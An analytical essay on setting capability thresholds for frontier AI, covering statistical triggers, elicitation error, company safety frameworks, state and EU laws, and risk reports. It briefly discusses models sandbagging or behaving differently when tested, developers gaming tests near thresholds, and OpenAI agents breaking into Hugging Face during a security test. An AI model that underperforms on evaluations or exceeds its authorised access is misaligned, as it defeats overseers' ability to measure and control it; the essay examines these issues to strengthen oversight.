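The statistical dispute reflected a disagreement about how sure a court has to be. Alito objected that Smith had to show that his IQ *is* 70 or below, and had shown only that it could be. If all true scores were equally likely beforehand, a single score of 74 would leave about a 12% chance that the true score was 70 or less. That is well short of "more likely than not", but someone who thought a wrongful execution far worse than a wrongful reprieve might find it enough.

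### Choosing a trigger when one mistake is worse

The same reasoning gives a trigger for AI. Suppose a company must act if a model can complete at least 50% of some large class of dangerous tasks, and evaluators test it on 100 of them. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of the score near the threshold is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Suppose also that missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 9p, and acting has an expected loss of 1 − p. Acting is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 10%.

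If the error is normally distributed and all success rates were equally likely before the test, the chance that the true rate is above 50% reaches 10% when the score is 1.28 standard errors below 50%. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, that score is 50 − 1.28 × 5, or about 44%. The company should therefore act when the score reaches 44%, even though the threshold is 50%.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance of being over the line reaches | Trigger with 100 tasks | Trigger with 400 tasks |
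|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 10% | 43.6% | 46.8% |
| 99 | 1% | 38.4% | 44.2% |

How serious one kind of error is relative to the other is a value judgement, and people will argue about it. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) suggests measuring how averse to risk the affected parties are and converting that into a level of statistical confidence. Even a rough ratio is better than none, because a company that acts only at 50% probability has in effect treated the two errors as equally serious.

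The assumption about what was likely beforehand needs as much scrutiny. If the developer had expected the model to score about 38%, give or take 5 points, based on its predecessor, combining that forecast with a score of 44% would give an estimate of 41%. The chance that the model is over the threshold would then fall from more than 10% to about half a percent, and the trigger would rise to 53%, higher than the threshold itself. Forecasts can be good evidence, but a developer with a launch date shouldn't supply them.

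The tasks also have to be independent. If the 100 tasks consist of 20 problems in five near-identical versions each, the standard error is about 11 points and the trigger drops to 36%.

### Errors that more testing won't remove

The errors discussed so far are random, and a longer test reduces them. Other errors shift the score in the same direction every time. The Supreme Court warned in *Hall* that several similar scores may all be wrong if the test is flawed or people consistently give it in a flawed way.

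For AI, the most familiar example is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's best performance with good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. The set-up can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from software that preserved its reasoning. A determined attacker may find a better set-up than the evaluators did.

Suppose evaluators believe that their set-up lowers the model's score by about 8 points, but could easily be wrong by 6 points either way. The total uncertainty is now √(5² + 6²), or 7.8 points, and the trigger becomes 50 − 8 − 1.28 × 7.8, or 32%. Increasing the test from 100 tasks to 10,000 would nearly eliminate the random error but raise the trigger only to 34%. The money for the extra tasks would be better spent on finding out how good the elicitation is.

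A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Moore*, the Texas court similarly suspected that the prisoner had a reason to do badly, since he could be executed if he scored high. The Supreme Court didn't let that suspicion narrow the range around his score. With AI, the same suspicion is a reason to distrust reassuring results. If evaluators think there is a 12% chance that a model has the dangerous ability and is concealing it, and they treat missing a dangerous model as nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should act however low the score is. Only separate evidence about sandbagging would change that, such as whether the model's score leaps after it is trained directly on the tasks.

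Finally, a score measures how a model performed on the day of the test. After release, users build better tools around it and, if the developer publishes its weights, can train it further. If such improvements add 2 points a month and the next evaluation is three months away, the trigger needs to be another 6 points lower.

These corrections are all guesses to some degree. Alito's point about IQ applies here too, because most problems with a capability test make the model look weaker than it is. The important exceptions are leaked questions and cheating, which evaluators can look for in the transcripts. Once they rule those out, a model's best result is usually more informative than its average.

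### Signs of a badly placed cut

One warning sign is that models change level when retested. With a trigger at 44%, a model whose true success rate is 44% will land on different sides of the trigger in two independent tests about half the time. At a true rate of 40% this happens about 36% of the time, and at 30% almost never. Some changes are unavoidable, but if most of the models that matter are close to the trigger, the test is too short to classify them reliably.

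Overall agreement can hide the problem. Imagine that a regulator tests 100 models twice, and five are over the line each time. The two rounds agree on 94 models, which sounds excellent, but only two of the five were over the line both times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.37. That counts as "fair" on a popular scale. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that this scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. The number of models that changed category is easier to understand than kappa.

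Scores that bunch just below the line suggest a different fault. If 18 of the 20 models that score within four points of a trigger fall below it, chance is a poor explanation. Developers may have retested until they got a convenient score, or trained their models to do worse on that particular test. They may also have held back the models that scored higher, as the rule intended. A second test with no consequences can help distinguish these explanations, because gaming the first test shouldn't lower scores on the second.

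A third sign is that models reach the top of the test before they reach the threshold. A quiz on laboratory methods can reassure people while models fail it. Once every model scores 95%, the quiz no longer shows whether any of them could guide a novice through the work, so the developer has no test result to signal that a model has reached the threshold. Scores near the maximum also give less precise estimates of ability. Under the item response model, 100 questions that a system answers correctly 95% of the time estimate its ability less than half as precisely as 100 questions that it gets right half the time. The test should therefore include plenty of questions that are hard for a system at the threshold, and evaluators should start writing a replacement long before scores approach the maximum.

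### Buffers, repeats and independent measures

The usual remedy is a buffer zone, so that developers act before a model reaches the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that because developers can't run evaluations constantly, they set buffers in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods. They then look for test results that would show that a model is that far from the threshold.

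*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes basing the warning on precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do a dangerous task. This is attractive because evaluators can often test a small skill directly. But it fails if the skill turns out to be unnecessary, or if a human accomplice can supply it.

With all the allowances above, the buffer would lower the trigger from 50% to 26%. If scores rise 2 points a month, the rule would take effect a year early, and it would also apply to models that would never have become dangerous. Developers will then press for a narrower buffer or stop taking the rule seriously. One compromise follows the courts' approach to IQ. A score inside the buffer leads to temporary precautions and a more thorough investigation, such as a trial with human novices. The developer can lift the precautions if the investigation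 goes well.

Repeated testing narrows the buffer only if it uses new tasks. GPT-5 got the same result every time on most of METR's medium-length tasks, so running them again would have added little information. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and experts have to write and check each one. Developers must also choose the rule for combining results before testing begins. If a developer runs five equally good tests, each with a standard error of 5 points, and reports only the lowest score, that score will be nearly 6 points too low on average.

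Using several different measures can reduce errors that repeating one test can't. Averaging three tests with independent errors cuts a standard error of 5 points to 2.9. If the errors correlate at 0.6, perhaps because the same team used the same weak prompts, the standard error falls only to 4.3. Independent errors therefore require different evaluators and methods, as well as different questions.

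A stricter option is to act if *any* of the three tests reaches the trigger. If the tests' errors are independent and the trigger is 44%, a model at the 50% threshold would score below the trigger on a given test about 10% of the time and on all three about 0.1% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 40%, which would reach the trigger on a single test 24% of the time, would reach it on at least one of the three 56% of the time.

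## Attaching safety measures and legal duties to thresholds

Companies mostly attach safeguards to thresholds, such as tighter security around a model or filters on what it will answer, while legislators mostly attach duties to test, publish and report. The frameworks also differ in what they measure and in who decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

### What three companies measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, each for a particular danger:

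- **Known weapons.** A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **New weapons.** A model can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and are capable enough that they could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.
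- **Automated research.** Either AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do, since a model without access to anything important can't sabotage much. In the last threshold, "doubled" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would make the yearly gain 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

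For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users who are exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development, and external review of its risk assessments. The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

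OpenAI uses two capability levels for each danger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

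*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, lists biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement as the three main categories. A model rated High in any of them needs security controls, and one rated High in either of the first two also needs protection against misuse. This is sensible because a filter on users' questions does little about a model that speeds up its own developer's research, while security can stop a rival from stealing the model.

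The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its approach to misalignment is more exploratory. Early-warning tests are supposed to show when a model is getting close to a level. The company's internal governance bodies then decide whether the safeguards are adequate for release, and for some AI research abilities they also review large-scale internal use.

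### What the law measures

Legislators have mostly preferred a general figure, such as the amount of computation used in training. In the EU, a developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. Developers of designated models have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it is an exception, but has to show why these duties shouldn't apply.

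California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess their own thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

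SB 53 uses general computation and revenue figures to determine which companies must have specific thresholds, but lets each company choose its own. The law makes a company's once voluntary promises enforceable, though the company can still change them if it publishes the new version with a justification. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses much the same computation and revenue figures but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws and for the EU's.

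The federal arrangements are harder to describe because the government has published little about them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what ability or score would lead officials to object to a release.

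In September, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Such controls can apply whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they depend on the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

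| Framework | What sets off action | General or specific | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with weapons, scope for sabotage, automated research | Specific, although the research threshold uses overall AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Specific | Company leadership, on advice |
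| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Specific | Internal governance bodies |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | General | European Commission |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | General | The law sets the figures; the developer sets its own specific thresholds |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | General | Much the same, with a state oversight office |
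| US access before release | Not public | Unknown | Federal government |

### Acting because nobody could rule a danger out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, with only preliminary test results and expert opinion. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

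OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Staff were expected to stop any activity that triggered one of the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

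This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. Anthropic had acted on similar uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But OpenAI attributes the slowdown both to Astra and to an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Astra took no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had rated its previous models High in hacking, below Critical, so the attack apparently came from a model rated below the Critical threshold.

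OpenAI also had to work out much of its response late. The commentary on its 2025 framework had noted that the company had not specified what it would do at the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI was still defining its new security requirements and moving work into environments that met them. A threshold gives much less warning if the developer starts designing safeguards only after a model reaches it.

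The best-known safety restriction of 2026, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, seems to have come from Anthropic's judgement about that one model rather than from a threshold in its policy. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the discovery of the model's hacking ability to March, a month before Anthropic announced the programme. Hacking isn't among the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, and the changelog mentions no removal of a hacking threshold after the February rewrite.

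Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that such frameworks cover only dangers that somebody has named and can measure. OpenAI's 2025 revision had removed persuasion from its framework and put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a research category while the company developed tests for them. Mythos suggests that a policy needs a general clause that lets the company act on dangers the policy doesn't list. But such a clause is a poor substitute for a threshold, because nobody can hold the company to it if the company chooses not to make the judgement that would trigger it.

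### A threshold that changed as models approached it

Anthropic's research threshold is hard to measure, and the company can change it. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of the two. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it wanted, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

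Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In April it clarified that the doubling referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. In July it clarified that the threshold also isn't met if AI doubles the pace of progress while other causes, such as a chip shortage, halve it. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace isn't evidence of that. This position is coherent, but it means that AI could do most of a company's research without the threshold being met.

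The assessment in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is dated one week after that revision. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at that point was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. Around the same time, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner reports. In an amended version on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold.

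It is unclear what that determination requires. Under the policy, a *model* that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and a heavily redacted report on such a model must go to an outside reviewer. But Anthropic based its determination on the models it expects to build. Anthropic also promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise applies only while it is clearly ahead of every competitor.

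### From fixed levels to risk reports

Anthropic's 2023 policy assigned levels to both models and safeguards. In October 2024, the company redefined the levels as packages of safeguards only. The same revision dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer and extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six. It also turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. The company now believed that this ability, at the level it had first described, didn't need the stricter safeguards.

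In March 2025, Anthropic stopped promising to define the tests for each new level in advance. One reason, according to the changelog, was that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In May 2025, when it first applied its stricter safeguards, it dropped the requirement that they protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, so a few employees able to steal a model made little difference.

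Some of these changes corrected mistakes. A threshold that requires expensive security for a harmless ability wastes effort that could go to a dangerous one. But most of the changes also gave the company more freedom, and several came as its models were approaching the thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards, so the company had to show a safe distance. The current wording for automated research counts the threshold as met if the company determines that a model has met it, so the company can now usually proceed when it is unsure.

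Anthropic has replaced the fixed rule with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the risk of sabotage is low by making a series of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop the harm that remains. Each claim has its own evidence, and a reader can reject one without rejecting the rest.

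Outside reviewers have found some of these arguments weak. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August claim about sabotage. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

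The August estimate therefore still depended on a judgement about capability, even though it was no longer a simple threshold. If limited ability is the main reason for reassurance, that reassurance weakens as models improve. The review was also limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for the later review of automated research, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

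Risk reports have a clear advantage in that they can cover the safeguards as well as the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of that report, says that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. A capability threshold would have shown nothing wrong during those months, because the model had crossed it and the company had announced the required safeguards, even though part of them wasn't working.

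### How far a general score predicts a specific danger

An overall index or a count of operations is easy to produce and hard to dispute, whereas a good test of biological risk may need months of work by scarce specialists. The usefulness of the index or count as a warning depends on whether dangerous abilities rise along with other abilities.

Dangerous capabilities rise with general capability to some extent. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that models with higher general capability also scored higher on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. We would expect this from the positive manifold, especially since a virology quiz resembles the quizzes that make up a general index.

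A high score on biology questions isn't enough to establish that a model is dangerous, because the model may not help people do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus. The models were already good at biology questions, but about 5% of the novices with access to them completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its models are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how much help a current model could give.

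The clearest evidence on hacking comes from Mythos Preview, which was months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A general score could have predicted that its hacking would improve, but not by how much.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose general scores and hacking scores correlate at 0.9 across models, and a new model's general score predicts a hacking score half a standard deviation below the danger line. The typical error of that prediction is

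√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 standard deviations.

If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 13% chance that the model is over the threshold. With a correlation of 0.68, which Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, the typical error is 0.73 and the chance rises to 25%. Someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should take precautions once the chance reaches 10%, so in both cases the general score alone would justify precautions for a model that is probably safe. A direct test of hacking could show that they are unnecessary.

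The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. If a company trains a model heavily to work as a programming agent, the old correlation may not hold for it. General scores are therefore least reliable for specialised models, which is a weakness in a rule meant to catch specialised dangers.

Thresholds based on operation counts also go out of date. If better methods triple the efficiency of training each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after three years a developer needs only 1/27 of the computation to reach the same ability. A model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²³, far below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, as training runs grow, more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold. The Commission can change the figure, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

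OpenAI now uses a different kind of general trigger, a comparison with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. It requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model "of Sol capability or higher". This comparison requires no absolute scale, and staff know what Sol can do. But a new model could be weaker than Sol overall and stronger at hacking, so the company still needs to say which abilities count.

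### When to test again

The theories of ability discussed earlier suggest that an old result can become unreliable even if nobody has trained the model on anything dangerous. If one ability helps others develop, or many tasks depend on the same process, a change in that ability or process can affect results on other tasks.

Suppose an attack needs planning, exploitation and memory, and a model succeeds at planning 90% of the time, exploitation 90% and memory 10%. If the parts are independent, it completes 8% of attacks. The developer then adds a memory tool that raises the success rate for memory to 90%, and the model completes 73%. An index that averages twenty abilities, only one of which is memory, would rise by only 4 points, so a developer who waited for a large rise in the index would miss the change.

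A new tool, a longer memory or a new training method is therefore a reason to retest, regardless of any change in the overall score. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this by requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. The August Risk Report also lists, as one of its limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

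Even a simple timetable is hard to follow. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The delay was harmless and probably made the tests better. The missing techniques were more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and checking whether tests were done on time would not reveal the weakness.

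Tests also become less useful as AI improves. According to the outside reading of the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had reached their ceiling, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that research-related abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other quantities to track: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A figure like this won't reach a ceiling until it nears 100%, but the models' ratings need an independent check before anyone attaches a duty to them.

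### Fixed lines, graduated duties and risk estimates

With a fixed threshold, everyone knows in advance what will happen, so a company can plan for it and a court or an employee can check whether the company kept its word. A fixed threshold is also harder to bargain away during a launch, when managers may easily persuade themselves that this model is an exception. The protection is limited, however, because a company that writes its own threshold can change it, as Anthropic's record shows.

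Fixed thresholds also give developers a strong incentive to stay just below them. Suppose the safeguards required above 50% on some test cost $10 million. A developer whose model scores 51% can save the whole sum by lowering the score two points. If the cost of the required safeguards instead rose evenly from zero at 30% to $10 million at 70%, lowering the score two points would save only $500,000. Graduated duties also make more sense when the danger rises smoothly.

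Still, many safeguards can't be introduced gradually. A company either releases a model to the public or doesn't, and a filter that covers half the dangerous questions may be of little use. A scale with dozens of steps would also create dozens of boundaries for the company and its regulator to dispute. Most organisations can probably apply no more than three or four sets of duties consistently.

The alternative is to set a risk threshold, which limits risk directly. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a set amount. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to limit and a risk estimate can take safeguards and attackers into account. But risk thresholds are much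 harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, at least until risk estimates improve.

Suppose, for example, that society will accept at most 0.001 extra successful biological attacks a year from a model, 50 groups a year seriously attempt one, and safeguards stop nine out of ten groups from getting useful help. Five groups then get help, so the acceptable increase in each group's chance of success is at most 0.001/5, or 0.02 percentage points. This gives evaluators a target derived from a stated level of harm. But if the true number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 500, the limit could range from 0.2 down to 0.002 percentage points, and no trial with human novices could measure differences that small.

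Cotra (2026) also argues, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human oversight. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra concludes that it is too early to rely on auditors to verify companies' risk estimates, because companies aren't yet making standardised, verifiable claims.

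I think this supports the order that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose. Risk estimates are useful for deciding where to set a threshold and for finding failures that a capability test can't detect, such as Anthropic's faulty filters. But they are a poor basis for the final decision when they come from the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers publish their disagreement but not stop a release.

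Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since argued for firmer rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would combine risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research, and measures to pace the whole frontier. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models on the same day so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the company's decision to slow down. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. That condition would be worth adding to any capability threshold, provided that someone other than the developer judges whether the filters are good enough.

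### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to keep its models from helping people hack or build biological weapons. It tracks its models on a general capability index, where its best score usually rises one point a month, and it has a private test for each danger. It sets the danger line on the hacking test at 50% but begins precautions at 26%, to allow for measurement error, weak elicitation and later improvements.

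The developer uses the index to decide when to start testing. Hacking scores have been rising by two percentage points for every point on the index, and the last model scored 4%, so on trend a model would reach 26% after the index had risen another 11 points. But one ability can move ahead of the rest, as one did by about seven months with Mythos Preview. The developer therefore reserves seven of the 11 points for a jump of that size and runs the full hacking test once the index has risen four points.

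If the new model scores 12%, the trend leaves only seven points. The reserve takes up all seven, so the developer has to test every new version from then on. The index therefore saves work only while the danger is far away. The developer also repeats the tests after any major change to training, tools or memory, and at least every six months.

The specific tests then decide the safeguards:

| Result for one danger | What the developer does |
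|---|---|
| Below 26% | Releases the model with ordinary safeguards |
| 26% to 50%, or no reliable result | Limits access to vetted users, tightens security and monitoring, and completes a more realistic trial within 90 days |
| Above 50% | Releases the model generally only after outside testers have tried and failed to get round the safeguards for that danger |

A low score in biology can't offset a high score in hacking. If a model scores 30% in hacking and 5% in biology, it needs filters against hacking but no new ones for biology. Protection against theft depends on the higher of the two scores, because a thief would get the whole model. The developer prepares the safeguards for the bottom row before any model reaches the middle row, so it doesn't have to invent them in a hurry.

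A committee with no responsibility for sales sets these figures before testing begins, and an outside evaluator confirms the results. The committee can correct a bad threshold, but it can't loosen one for a model that is already in testing. If a serious incident involves a model that scored below 26%, the middle row applies to that model immediately.

All the figures expire on 1 June 2027. Before then, the committee compares the index's predictions with the results of the specific tests, replaces any test that models have nearly mastered, and considers dangers that aren't yet on the list. If the committee hasn't renewed the figures by that date, every new model gets the precautions in the middle row until they are renewed.
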